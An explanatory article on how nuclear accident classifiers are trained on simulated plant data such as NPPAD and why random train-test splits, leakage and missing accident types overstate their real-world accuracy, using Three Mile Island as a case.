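# Testing nuclear accident classifiers on events their simulations left out

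## What accident classifiers do and how they are trained

A nuclear accident classifier is a program that takes the sensor record of a nuclear power plant (pressures, temperatures, flows, water levels, radiation readings) and outputs the name of the accident under way. It is meant to help the control room operators, who must work out what happened after the reactor shuts down automatically, under stress and among many alarms. Choi and Lee (2020) explain in *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* that the written emergency procedures branch by accident type, so a wrong diagnosis sends the operators into the wrong recovery tasks. They cite Three Mile Island in 1979, where a relief valve stuck open while its indicator showed it closed. The operators misread the situation and switched off the safety injection that had started automatically to cool the core.

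Classifiers learn from examples, nearly all of which come from simulation. Developers must choose a finite list of accident types, severities and starting conditions to simulate, and this list is called the accident catalogue. A real event that no catalogue entry represents is an unmodelled event, and most classifiers have no output for it.

### The reactor and its accidents

About two-thirds of operating power reactors are pressurised water reactors, which keep water in two separate loops. Pumps drive the primary loop's water through the reactor core, where fission heats it to roughly 300 °C. The pressuriser, a tank of water and steam, uses electric heaters and a water spray to keep this loop at about 155 bar, so that the water stays liquid. The hot water leaves the reactor through a pipe called the hot leg, runs through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generator, and returns through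 the cold leg. The secondary loop's water boils outside those tubes, at a pressure about 100 bar lower. The steam drives the turbine and condenses, and feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generator. A containment building encloses the primary loop. Control rods and boron dissolved in the primary water limit the reactor's power by absorbing neutrons.

A transient is any change in plant conditions over time, whether a routine power change or an accident. Three of the accidents relevant here drain the primary loop. A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) starts with a break in a primary pipe. Water escapes into the containment, primary pressure falls, containment pressure rises, and emergency systems inject borated water. The speed depends on the size of the break. The *PCTRAN Generic Pressurized Water Reactor Simulator Exercise Handbook* (2019), from the International Atomic Energy Agency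 (IAEA), works through two simulated cases. After a 182 cm² break, primary pressure takes about 180 seconds to fall far enough for the accumulators (tanks of water under nitrogen pressure) to discharge. After a complete pipe break, it takes about 10 seconds.

A steam generator tube rupture also drains water from the primary loop, but into the secondary loop. In the handbook's simulation, about 120 tonnes an hour leak across at first, the water level rises in the affected steam generator, the radiation reading on its steam line climbs, and the reactor does not shut down until about 350 seconds. The third leak is a break in the letdown line, which carries a small, steady flow of primary water out for cleaning and chemical control. A break in the auxiliary building spills that water outside the containment.

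Other accidents begin in the secondary loop. In a steam line break, steam rushes out, the steam generator draws more heat from the primary loop, and the primary water cools and shrinks. Primary pressure therefore drops, much as in a LOCA, although no primary water has escaped. A feedwater line break eventually has roughly the opposite effect, because a steam generator without water stops removing heat. In a load rejection, the turbine suddenly takes less steam, for instance after a fault in its speed control. The primary water warms up, which slows the chain reaction, so core power falls after turbine power does.

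The last two act directly on the chain reaction. In a moderator dilution, water without boron enters the primary loop, and in a rod withdrawal, control rods move out of the core. Both raise the reactor's power without a leak.

Accidents with the same physical cause form an accident family. All breaks of a primary coolant pipe belong to one family, whatever their size.

### Where the training data come from

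Nuclear accidents are too rare to supply enough training data, and nobody can cause them in a commercial plant to collect more. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants*, give both reasons for using a simulator. They used PCTRAN to build Nuclear Power Plant Accident Data (NPPAD), which anyone can download. Most earlier studies used private datasets, so researchers could not compare their classifiers on the same data.

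PCTRAN solves a set of physical equations forward in time and writes out the results as if sensors had measured them. Reactor power comes from a pair of equations known as point kinetics:

$$\frac{dn}{dt}=\frac{\rho-\beta}{l}\,n+\lambda C,\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}=\frac{\beta}{l}\,n-\lambda C$$

Here $n$ is the neutron density, which sets the power, and $\rho$ is the reactivity, which is positive when the chain reaction grows and negative when it dies away. A small fraction $\beta$ of the neutrons appears late, from decaying fission products with concentration $C$ and decay constant $\lambda$; $l$ is the neutron lifetime. The simulation represents some accidents as changes in $\rho$, which rises when a control rod is withdrawn, and others as changes in the coolant's mass and energy balances. A pipe break adds an outflow to those balances, which are then used to calculate the falling pressure and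 changing temperatures. The heat crossing the steam generator tubes equals a transfer coefficient times the tube area times the temperature difference between the two loops.

These equations leave a lot out. Point kinetics treats the whole core as a single point, with no difference between its top and its bottom. The coolant model has two volumes, the mixture of steam and water in the pressuriser and the liquid everywhere else, with a boundary that moves between them. The IAEA, which distributes a two-loop version of PCTRAN, considers the general behaviour in transients accurate but states that the simulator is not for safety analysis. It also documents a specific gap. In a real large break, rising steam blocks the emergency water for a while and keeps it from reaching the core. The simulated version has no such phase, and it uncovers only the top of the core. (NPPAD comes from a three-loop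 version, which may differ in details.)

Qi and colleagues defend PCTRAN's fidelity by reporting that its simulation of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 matches the measured data. This is limited support, because few measurements survived that accident and Unit 1 was a boiling water reactor, a different design from the plant in NPPAD. They also cite the IAEA handbook as evidence that PCTRAN reproduced Three Mile Island accurately, but the IAEA writes there that the simulation follows only the general course of the accident and that its variables do not accurately represent the real ones.

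A classifier trained this way learns what PCTRAN computes for a tube rupture, which is probably close to a real rupture in outline but less accurate in detail. Real sensors may also be noisier. Partly for that reason, *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* includes records from an actual plant alongside PCTRAN data in its experiments.

### What is in NPPAD

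A run is one complete simulated or recorded transient, and NPPAD holds 1,217 of them. Every run starts at full power. A script inserts the accident at 20 seconds, and PCTRAN saves one sample every 10 seconds. The simulation continues for about 4,000 seconds on average, so an average run has about 400 samples. In *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) count 96 operating parameters that all the accident types share.

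The start time of the accident files needs checking before anyone uses them. The original description says they begin 20 seconds before the fault, but Ohemeng and Sheldon describe them as beginning at the fault. If the original description is right, the first two samples of each file show a healthy plant but are labeled as an accident.

The runs cover 18 operating conditions, one of them normal operation:

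| Conditions | Severity figure |
|---|---|
| LOCA in the hot leg; LOCA in the cold leg; steam line break inside containment; steam line break outside containment; feedwater line break | Break area, as % of 100 cm² |
| Tube rupture in steam generator A; tube rupture in steam generator B | % of one full tube rupture |
| Rod withdrawal; rod insertion | % withdrawn or inserted |
| Moderator dilution | % of unborated injection |
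| Load rejection | % of full load |
| Letdown line break | % of nominal letdown flow |
| Normal operation; loss of AC power; loss of coolant flow; turbine trip; anticipated transient without scram (the reactor fails to shut down); spark for a hydrogen burn | None |

Twelve accident types therefore vary in severity. The other six conditions appear to have a single run each. Ohemeng and Sheldon found only one file for normal operation, with 302 samples, and a tester can check the other five by counting the files in the repository. If all six have a single run, 1,211 runs remain for the twelve graded types. That is about a hundred each, which is consistent with severity increasing in steps of one per cent. Neighbouring runs would then be nearly identical, which affects any test score.

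The severity scale also limits the size of the LOCAs in this dataset. If the scale stops at 100%, the largest break is 100 cm². The IAEA's example of a small break is 182 cm², and its example of a large one is 2,800 cm². A classifier could then score perfectly on the NPPAD LOCA runs without ever processing a large LOCA.

NPPAD seems to cover the accidents that its simulator, PCTRAN, could readily produce, although Qi and colleagues write that they simulated almost all the possible nuclear accidents. The PCTRAN handbook lists 20 malfunction slots that a user can switch on, and these include 16 of NPPAD's 17 accidents, all except the feedwater line break. Choosing accidents this way is sensible for building a dataset, but the resulting list is a poor guide to what can happen in a plant. The dataset also leaves out accidents in which a mitigation system also fails, such as a LOCA in which an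 injection pump does not start. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that such combinations are "too numerous to cover".

Other datasets cover different ranges of accidents. *A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module* (2024) covers only six basic faults, each at 50%, 75% and 100% power, plus three combined faults at full power. *Deep Transformer Networks for Time Series Classification* (2021) uses 10,000 simulated scenarios, eight times the number of runs in NPPAD, but covers a much narrower range of accidents because every scenario starts with a station blackout (a complete loss of AC power).

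Sample counts can mislead even more. The dataset in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) contains 17,200 LOCA samples. The simulator modeled 20 break sizes for 15 minutes each and saved one sample per second. The fault began at 40 seconds, which left 860 samples per run after it. Twenty runs give exactly 17,200 samples, so the dataset covers only 20 different LOCAs.

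### From sensor record to label

The NPPAD run for a 40 cm² hot-leg break, for example, is a table with about 400 rows, one per sample, and 96 columns, one per sensor channel. The channels have very different units, so the first step is usually to rescale each one to a common range. The second step is to cut the run into short windows, which are the classifier's input. With windows of 10 samples (100 seconds) that advance one sample at a time, 400 samples yield 391 windows. Each window gets the run's label, "LOCA, hot leg".

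A neural network then turns each window into one number per class. Choi and Lee, who trained on data from a different simulator, used a gated recurrent unit with one hidden layer of 64 nodes. It reads the samples in order and keeps a running summary $h_t$ of what has come so far:

$$h_t=(1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1}+u_t\odot\tilde h_t$$

At each time step, the network computes a candidate summary $\tilde h_t$ from the new sample and the old summary. It also computes $u_t$, values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the candidate replaces the old summary. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Because each summary depends on the previous one, the network can respond to the order of events, such as a pressure drop before a temperature rise. It computes a score $z_i$ for each of the $K$ classes from the final summary.

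The last step is the softmax function, which converts the scores into shares:

$$S(z)_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Every share is positive, and the shares add up to one because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. During training, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the share of the correct class on the training windows. In use, the classifier outputs the class with the largest share as the label.

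This makes the program a closed-set classifier, which means it can only answer with one of the classes it was trained on. The table shows the arithmetic with invented scores for a classifier with three classes. The first pair of columns is for a LOCA, and the second is for an event that resembles none of the three classes, so every score is low.

| Class | Score, LOCA | Share | Score, unlisted event | Share |
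|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA | 4 | 0.84 | −3 | 0.84 |
| Tube rupture | 2 | 0.11 | −5 | 0.11 |
| Steam line break | 1 | 0.04 | −6 | 0.04 |

The shares are identical in both cases, so an operator would see "LOCA, 84%" both times. (They don't add up to exactly 1.00 because of rounding.) Every score in the second case is 7 lower than in the first, so a factor of $e^{-7}$ appears in each numerator and in the denominator, and it cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the network matched the event badly with all three classes, that information was in the raw scores, and softmax discarded it.

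The program names a class even when the network is undecided. If three classes have equal scores, each gets a share of one third, and the program outputs whichever class comes first. With $K$ classes, the largest share cannot fall below $1/K$. A builder can add a rule that outputs "unknown" when the largest share is low, but this would not help in the example above, where the share is high. Real scores for an unlisted event need not be low either, because training did not determine what they should be. If normal operation is one of the classes, as in NPPAD, the program may even label an accident "normal operation".

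Three Mile Island would have been an unmodelled event for a classifier trained on NPPAD. In the IAEA's account, the main feedwater failed, closed valves blocked the auxiliary feedwater, and then the relief valve on the pressuriser stuck open. NPPAD has no label for a stuck relief valve or for this combination of failures, but the classifier would still have output one of its 18 labels. "LOCA" would have been useful, since coolant was escaping. In the handbook's pipe breaks, though, the water level in the pressuriser falls along with the pressure. At Three Mile Island the level rose while the coolant drained away, and the operators, who believed the relief valve was closed, turned off the injection. The falling pressure fits a LOCA but the rising level does not, and a network trained on pipe breaks would have had no example of the two together.

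## Why test runs from the same simulations overstate reliability

Developers usually test an accident classifier on simulations from the same set used to train it. In a random split, they shuffle the runs, or time windows cut from them, train on about 80%, and report the accuracy on the other 20%. The test covers only accidents in the simulation catalogue, so a classifier that would mislabel Three Mile Island can still score 99%.

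### What a random split measures

A test score fairly estimates a classifier's error on new events if the test data and the new events are drawn independently from the same distribution. In a random split, the test data come from the developer's simulation script, which covers the listed accident types over the simulated range of severities, using one starting state and one set of equations. The score therefore estimates how often the classifier would err on more runs of that script.

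The control room needs the error on real events. If $p$ is the share of real events that fall outside the accident catalogue, then

$$E_{\text{real}}=(1-p)\,E_{\text{in}}+p\,E_{\text{out}}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error on real events inside the catalogue and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the error on those outside it. A closed-set classifier has no correct name for an event outside its list, so $E_{\text{out}}$ is 1. With 99% accuracy inside the catalogue and $p$ = 10%, the real error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, and the real accuracy is 89.1%.

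| Share of real events outside the catalogue | Real accuracy with 99% inside | Real accuracy with 99.9% inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Raising accuracy inside the catalogue from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of the errors there, but at $p$ = 10% it raises overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. These values of $p$ are illustrative; estimating the real one is a separate problem. Setting $E_{\text{out}}$ to 1 is somewhat harsh, because a wrong name can still point the operators to a useful procedure, as "LOCA" would have done at Three Mile Island. A tester who wants to credit such answers has to decide before the test which wrong names count as useful.

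A random split provides no data on $E_{\text{out}}$. It also tends to underestimate $E_{\text{in}}$, because the test runs resemble the training runs more closely than a real accident would.

### Near-copies in the training data

The crudest cause of inflated test scores is cutting the runs into windows before splitting the data into training and test sets. With windows of 10 samples that advance one sample at a time, each window shares nine samples with the next and overlaps 18 others in total. If each window has an 80% chance of going into training, the chance that none of those 18 does is 0.2¹⁸, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Practically every test window therefore contains readings that the network was trained on, with the correct label.

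This is an example of data leakage, in which a flaw in collecting, splitting or preparing the data gives the model information about the test answers that it would not have in use. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) measured the effect using records of cyberattacks on a power grid. When the researchers split the rows at random, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in training, almost always a row a few positions away in the same file. When they held out whole files instead and changed nothing else, the macro-F1 of the same model, an ensemble of decision trees, fell by 0.31. Macro-F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes.

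The leak also distorted the ranking of models. As the share of near-copies increased, the scores of some model types rose much more steeply than those of others (the slopes differed 27-fold), and the types that gained most tended to score highest on the random split. A developer who picks the top scorer on that split may be picking the model that is best at recognising near-copies.

A tester can check for this by assigning whole runs to training or test before cutting any windows, then training and scoring the classifier again. Six of NPPAD's 18 classes cannot be split this way because each has only one run, as Ohemeng and Sheldon confirm. If a paper reports test accuracy for all 18 classes, the test windows for those six must come from their training runs, unless the paper used additional simulations.

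Splitting by run still leaves the neighbouring severities. Suppose an accident type has 100 runs, at severities of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and the developer picks 20 of them at random for the test. A test run somewhere inside the range has two immediate neighbours. The chance that both are also test runs is

$$\frac{19}{99}\times\frac{18}{98}\approx 0.035$$

so about 96% of these test runs have at least one immediate neighbour in training, and about 65% have both. A typical test item is a 41 cm² break, and the classifier has already trained on breaks of 40 and 42 cm². A perfect score would show that it can interpolate across a gap of one or two square centimetres.

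A tester can find out how much the score depends on this by holding out a continuous band of severities instead of scattered ones. If the runs from 40% to 60% are held out, the 50% run is 11 steps from the nearest training run. Holding out everything above 80% is a harder test because the classifier has to extrapolate. Holding out everything below 10% is also harder, because a leak there is slow and the record stays close to normal operation for a long time.

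Some other catalogues are as dense as NPPAD. *Accurate Classification of Minor Leaks in Primary Loop Systems* cites work by Obra and Miwa, who simulated 428 LOCAs with rupture sizes from 1% to 99% and identified the break location with 94–99% accuracy. If those runs cover four locations evenly, there are 107 per location, or roughly one for each percentage point. If the runs were split randomly into training and test sets, nearly every test break would have a training break of almost the same size at the same location.

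The choice of severities can also make a test easy. Stefenon and Yow (2026), in *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization*, simulated their PCTRAN malfunctions with parameters of up to 1,000% of normal. Extreme faults change the sensor readings a lot, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a classifier handles mild ones.

### Conditions that every run shares

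Near-copies are a problem between particular pairs of runs. Other causes of inflated test results affect every run, so no way of dividing the runs will expose them.

All NPPAD runs start at full power, as do all the runs in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*. At half power, temperatures and steam flows start from different values, so a reading that distinguishes two accidents at full power may not distinguish them there. Stefenon and Yow cite work by Lin and colleagues in which convolutional networks trained at a single power level overfitted and generalised poorly to other levels. *A novel transfer CNN with spatiotemporal input* also describes inconsistent accuracy under different operating parameters as a significant obstacle to using these methods in real plants. Testers can check for this problem by simulating the listed accidents again at two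 or three other power levels and scoring the classifier on those runs without retraining it.

A related problem is that if every fault begins 40 seconds into the run, a classifier can separate the healthy part of each accident run from the faulty part using elapsed time alone. Ohemeng and Sheldon removed the time column from their inputs, a sensible precaution that may not be enough. A channel that accumulates over the run, such as total hydrogen generated, can also indicate elapsed time. To check for this, a tester can simulate a few runs in which the fault starts after 5 or 15 minutes of steady operation. A classifier that has learned the physics should still identify the accident about as quickly after the fault starts.

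If the simulator, PCTRAN, computes too fast a pressure drop for a certain break, the training and test runs contain the same mistake, so it does not lower the score. PCTRAN's signals are also cleaner than a real plant's. Ohemeng and Sheldon point out that it does not faithfully reproduce sensor noise and calibration drift, and that the correlations between real sensors change as the fuel burns up, the control rods move and the coolant chemistry varies. They therefore advise treating their detection rates as an upper bound on performance in the field.

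Part of this is easy to test. Someone with the trained classifier can add noise, a constant offset or a slow drift to the test runs only, and see how quickly the accuracy falls. Adding the same noise to all the data is less informative, because the classifier is then tested on the kind of noise it trained on. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* does this with 5% Gaussian noise and leaves other kinds to future work. Noise tests also don't check the simulator's equations. Checking those requires another simulator or records from a plant.

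The training and test runs also share the same list of classes. A reader can check this in a test report by counting the test runs whose accident family is absent from training. In a random split the count is normally zero, so the score contains no information about $E_{\text{out}}$. A developer can get some of that information by keeping entire families out of training and then testing the classifier on them.

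### Scaling and tuning on the test data

A careful split can still leak through the steps around it. Many studies rescale each sensor channel with

$$x_{\text{norm}}=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

and the question is which runs supplied the minimum and maximum. If they come from all the data, the test runs have influenced the inputs of the classifier. The effect on the score is probably small in most cases, but it hides a problem that would appear in a plant. An accident more severe than any in the training data produces scaled values above 1 or below 0, which the network has never received. When the test runs help to set the limits, no test value can ever fall outside them. The check is to compute the limits from the training runs alone, then train and score the classifier again.

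Stefenon and Yow describe standardising their features while loading the data, in the same step that sets the number of parts for cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and uses each in turn as the test set. If their code standardises the data before dividing it, information from the test set leaks into training in every round.

Tuning on the test data can inflate measured accuracy much more. Developers try many configurations of a network, varying settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Suppose someone tries 50 configurations, all with a true accuracy of 95%, and scores each on the same 100 independent test runs. The scores will differ by luck alone, and if the configurations' errors are unrelated, the best of the 50 will score about 99% on average. In practice, hard runs are hard for most configurations, so their errors overlap and the best score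 is inflated less.

The standard remedy is to choose the configuration using a third portion of the data, the validation set, and to use the test set only once, at the end. A reader of a test report should look for how many configurations the developer tried and which data the developer used to choose between them. In Stefenon and Yow's study, the highest accuracy in the configuration search was 98.0%. The search used 50 samples in five parts, so a single error would give 98.0%, and this was the best result of many trials. Their average over 50 repeated trials, above 96%, is a safer figure to quote.

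### Three published accuracies near 99%

*Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* reports 98.80% for a convolutional network called ETCN, which distinguishes LOCA, steam line break, tube rupture and normal operation. The study divides the data 6:2:2 into training, validation and test sets before cutting it into two-minute windows. That is the right order, but it prevents leakage between the sets only if each run was kept whole within one set. The description does not specify whether the study divided the data by run, by blocks of time within each run, or by single samples.

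The normal class has 3,300 samples. The 60 accident runs (20 severities for each of three accidents) contain 40 healthy seconds each, which makes 2,400 samples, and one steady 15-minute run supplies the other 900. Because 40 seconds is too short to fill a two-minute window, all complete windows of normal operation come from the steady run, unless the researchers padded the short stretches or joined them together. The plots of the test data appear to include all four conditions, so the steady run probably supplied windows for both training and testing. It remains unclear whether individual accident runs also supplied windows for both.

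Even if the study split its data by run, which is the favourable reading, the test set has only about four runs per accident, or 12 in all. Misdiagnosing one run from start to finish would lower accuracy by around eight percentage points. About 88% of the test runs inside the severity range would also have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The study trained every network 20 times but seems to have kept the same split throughout, so the repetitions show only the effect of the random initial weights, not the effect of which 12 runs were tested.

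The study also describes its tuning inconsistently, giving the criterion for choosing a configuration as validation loss in one passage and accuracy on the test data in another. If the study used test accuracy, the search maximised the same number that the study reports, which would make 98.80% too high as an estimate for new runs. This would not explain why ETCN beat a plain convolutional network by six points, because the study tuned the competitors the same way.

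*Deep Transformer Networks for Time Series Classification* reports a score of 99.0% on a large test set of 1,916 runs, each of which is one simulated blackout scenario. The network predicts whether a blackout ends in core damage, not which type of accident is occurring. A run is labeled "core damage" if the highest temperature of the fuel cladding reaches 2,100 °F by the end. Because that running maximum is also one of the inputs, a rule with one threshold would score 100% on the raw data.

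The study rescales each variable within each run before passing it to the network, which removes the absolute temperature and makes the running maximum end at 1 whenever it rises at all. This makes the leak less severe than it first appears, although the network still receives the shape of the curve and related variables, such as the hydrogen that overheated cladding produces. The rescaling also needs the minimum and maximum over the entire run, including its end, which nobody knows while an accident is in progress. The researchers aim to identify the consequences early, but the 99.0% applies to finished runs. They also remark that the two outcomes are easy to tell apart, and all three types of network they tried scored between 98.9% and 99.0%. Answering "core damage" every time would have scored 62%.

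The highest figure is 99.88%, for a "physics-guided" Mamba network (a type of network for long sequences) by Ateya and Salman. Ohemeng and Sheldon, who report this figure second-hand, also give 97.1% for the first 100 seconds after the fault begins, which is closer to what operators need. They note that the data came from PCTRAN simulations of the CPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, so the result is not comparable with results on NPPAD. They don't give the number of runs or say whether the data were split by run or by window, so it is unclear whether 99.88% refers to new runs or to new windows of old ones.

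### The same model under two splits

A grouped split puts all the data from one source (a run, a file, a physical component) in either the training set or the test set. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning* compared grouped and random splits on power-grid data, and more studies have made such comparisons for diagnosing bearing faults from vibrations. In several of the bearing studies, accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40–60% under stricter splits meant to keep the test bearings out of training.

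Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, raise a good objection to these studies. Moving some bearings out of training leaves a smaller, less varied training set, which would make a model do worse anyway. They therefore trained one model and tested it on two sets of signals, one from bearings in the training set and the other from unseen bearings. Because both scores came from the same model, a smaller training set could not explain the lower score on unseen bearings, which they attribute to leakage.

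This design also works for accident classifiers. A tester can set some runs aside completely, train a classifier on a random 80% of the windows from the remaining runs, and then score that classifier on both the unused windows and the runs set aside. If both test sets have the same mix of accidents and severities, the gap between the two scores is how much splitting by window inflates the score.

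The size of this inflation on nuclear data is uncertain. It may be smaller than on real bearings, because simulated runs lack the quirks of manufacture and mounting that a network can memorise. The power-grid results also suggest a smaller effect in simulated data. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, holding out whole days lowered macro-F1 by only 0.009 and 0.026 on the simulated grids, compared with 0.31 on the attack records. But those grids had no near-copies to begin with, whereas NPPAD has many, both within runs and between neighbouring severities, so its inflation may well be larger than theirs.

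Ohemeng and Sheldon compared two ways of splitting nuclear data into training and test sets, though their comparison covers false alarms rather than accident classification. Their detector learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when a sample lies too far from it. When they trained it on 200 of NPPAD's 302 normal samples, chosen at random, it raised a false alarm on one of the other 102 (0.98%). When they trained it on the first 200 and tested it on the last 102, the false alarm rate rose to over 30%.

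Ohemeng and Sheldon defend the random split. They argue that the normal record drifts, with 52.1% of the sensor channels having a different distribution in the last part of the run, so a split by time measures the drift rather than the quality of the detector. This is a fair account of the cause, but a detector in a plant always works on data recorded after its training, so the drift would set off the alarm there too. One false alarm in 102 is also weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 5.34%, and even that assumes independent samples, which readings taken 10 seconds apart are not. Neither split gives a usable false alarm rate for a plant. Getting one would take normal records from several separate periods, as Ohemeng and Sheldon acknowledge.

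Holding out whole groups of data does not test a classifier on unfamiliar types of event if every group contains the same types. *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (2026) held out whole files of power-system data, and no model exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.45. The test was hard partly because one kind of attack in the data is designed to imitate a genuine fault. But every file contains the same 37 scenarios, so even this much stricter test included no unfamiliar type of event. Similarly, splitting NPPAD by run gives a better estimate of $E_{\text{in}}$ but does not measure $E_{\text{out}}$.

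### What random splits are good for

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 standard datasets for time-series classification and found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of them. In one dataset, 37% of the test series were exact copies of training series. The paper also notes that whether a split is valid depends on the task. A model that must recognise a known person needs to be tested on new recordings of that person, while a model that must recognise an activity in strangers needs to be tested on new people.

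By that standard, a random split of whole runs is a legitimate test of one thing an accident classifier must do. A real break of 40.5 cm² lies between two simulated ones, and the classifier has to interpolate between them. Holding out all breaks from 40% to 60% would understate how well the final classifier, trained on the full range, handles a break of 50 cm². If the simulator is accurate and the plant is at full power, the score from a random split by run is a reasonable estimate for accidents on the list. The same reasoning doesn't justify a random split by window, because a real accident is never a missing piece of a training run.

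Random splits also catch mistakes. A classifier that does badly on near-copies of its training data almost certainly has a fault in its code, such as swapped labels, sensor columns in the wrong order, or a scaling step applied in training but forgotten in testing. It makes sense to find these faults before spending weeks on new simulations.

The score is more useful when developers break it down by accident type and severity, which they often don't. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) criticises researchers working on a related problem, forecasting how a severe accident will develop, for judging their networks mainly by aggregate accuracy and rarely showing for which scenarios the forecasts hold. In the ETCN study, the simpler networks scored between 92% and 95% overall, but their errors were concentrated in tube ruptures,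 which they most often mislabelled as LOCAs. An operator who trusted that label would start the wrong recovery procedure.

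## Listing what the simulated accidents leave out

The tester's first job is to list the kinds of real events that the accident catalogue leaves out. The operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 faced an event that their training simulator could not reproduce.

### Three Mile Island and the training simulator

The accident at Unit 2 began shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The primary water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened to let steam out. The reactor shut down after 8 seconds. The valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

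Unlike a pipe break, this opening was at the top of the pressuriser, so steam escaped and lowered the pressure while water from the rest of the loop flowed in from below. The water level began to rise at 48 seconds because pumps were adding more water than the valve was letting out. By about 1 minute 45 seconds the steam generators had boiled dry, and the primary water heated up again and expanded. After five and a half minutes the pressure was so low that water boiled inside the reactor, and the steam pushed liquid into the pressuriser.

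The level reading therefore climbed while the reactor was losing water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument showed whether water covered the core. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill, because pressure is then hard to control. About four and a half minutes into the accident, they stopped one of the two emergency injection pumps and cut the other's flow to less than a tenth of what the two had originally delivered together. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted.

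A similar incident had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, describes how a relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection. The incident had no serious consequences, and both the NRC and the reactor's vendor, Babcock & Wilcox, disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events.

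The vendor also ran the simulator on which the Three Mile Island operators trained. The commission found that the simulator could not show a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure, and that the training left out accidents with several failures at once. Candidates from Three Mile Island had nevertheless scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations and operating tests. *Task I.A.4*, an NRC record of the work that followed the accident, cites studies that found the simulators of the time acceptable only near normal operation. They were especially weak where water and steam were present together.

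The operators' mistake is no evidence of how a neural network would have classified the same record. They were following a rule about full pressurisers that a classifier might not be taught. They also dismissed a temperature of up to 140 °C in the valve's drain pipe, because the pipe normally ran hot from a small leak. A classifier might have given that reading more weight or less. The case does show that a simulator can lack a whole combination of symptoms without anyone noticing, even when the trainees do well in their examinations. Such a gap can also go unnoticed when software is trained, especially if the same simulator supplies both the training runs and the test runs.

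### Eight ways to fall outside the catalogue

An event may have a physical cause that the catalogue lacks. If the pressuriser's spray valve sticks open, cold water keeps condensing the steam there, and primary pressure falls although nothing is leaking. NPPAD has no such accident, but *Abnormal Diagnosis using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) includes it among its 20 faults. PCTRAN itself offers some causes that NPPAD doesn't use, such as fuel failure at power.

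Several failures can also occur together. Three Mile Island combined a loss of feedwater, closed valves in the emergency feedwater lines and the stuck relief valve. Simulating every combination is impractical. NPPAD's 12 graded accident types form 66 pairs, and covering 100 severities of each fault would require 660,000 runs. Qi and colleagues needed more than 1,350 hours for 1,217 runs, so at the same pace the pairs would take about 84 years on one computer. At 16 times real time, the top speed of the IAEA's version, they would still take about five years. A tester doesn't need all of these runs. Using three severities per fault reduces them to 594, which would take about four weeks at the original pace.

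A dataset may include a type of fault but leave out some of its severities or locations. When Qi and colleagues checked PCTRAN's behaviour, they simulated a break of 2,300 cm², 23 times the apparent maximum in NPPAD, so the simulator can produce much larger breaks than the dataset contains. NPPAD's LOCAs are in the hot leg or the cold leg, never at the top of the pressuriser. Its tube ruptures are in steam generators A and B, although the simulated plant has three loops, so the dataset leaves out ruptures in the third steam generator unless the simulator lumps two of the loops together.

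Simulations can include an accident but leave out some of the reactor states it can start from. In the IAEA's list of starting conditions for PCTRAN, the primary water averages 306.9 °C at full power and 280.6 °C at "hot zero power", when the reactor is hot but producing almost nothing. A classifier trained only at full power could mistake the lower temperature for the cooling caused by a steam line break. The age of the fuel also matters, because the primary water contains less boron towards the end of a fuel cycle, so the same inflow of unborated water has a weaker effect on the chain reaction.

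Operators and safety systems can change the recorded readings after a fault. NPPAD's script inserts an accident and lets the simulation run, apparently without operator actions. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut the injection, drained more water through the letdown line and later switched off all four reactor coolant pumps, which were shaking because they were pumping steam as well as water. When a classifier is used in the control room, operators who act on its label also alter the readings it receives next.

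Sensors can fail too, with or without an accident. When choosing their scenarios, Park and colleagues sorted 737 event records from 1978 to 2018 into measurement defects, equipment faults, human error and other causes. Each group contains between 134 and 215 records, so measurement defects account for between 18% and 29% of the total. Six of the 20 faults in their catalogue are failures of pressure or level channels. The catalogue also includes an open relief valve, which their system identifies mainly from the valve's position signal in the example they show. At Three Mile Island, the panel light misled the operators about whether the relief valve was open. A stuck valve with a false position signal would be a harder test for this system than either fault alone.

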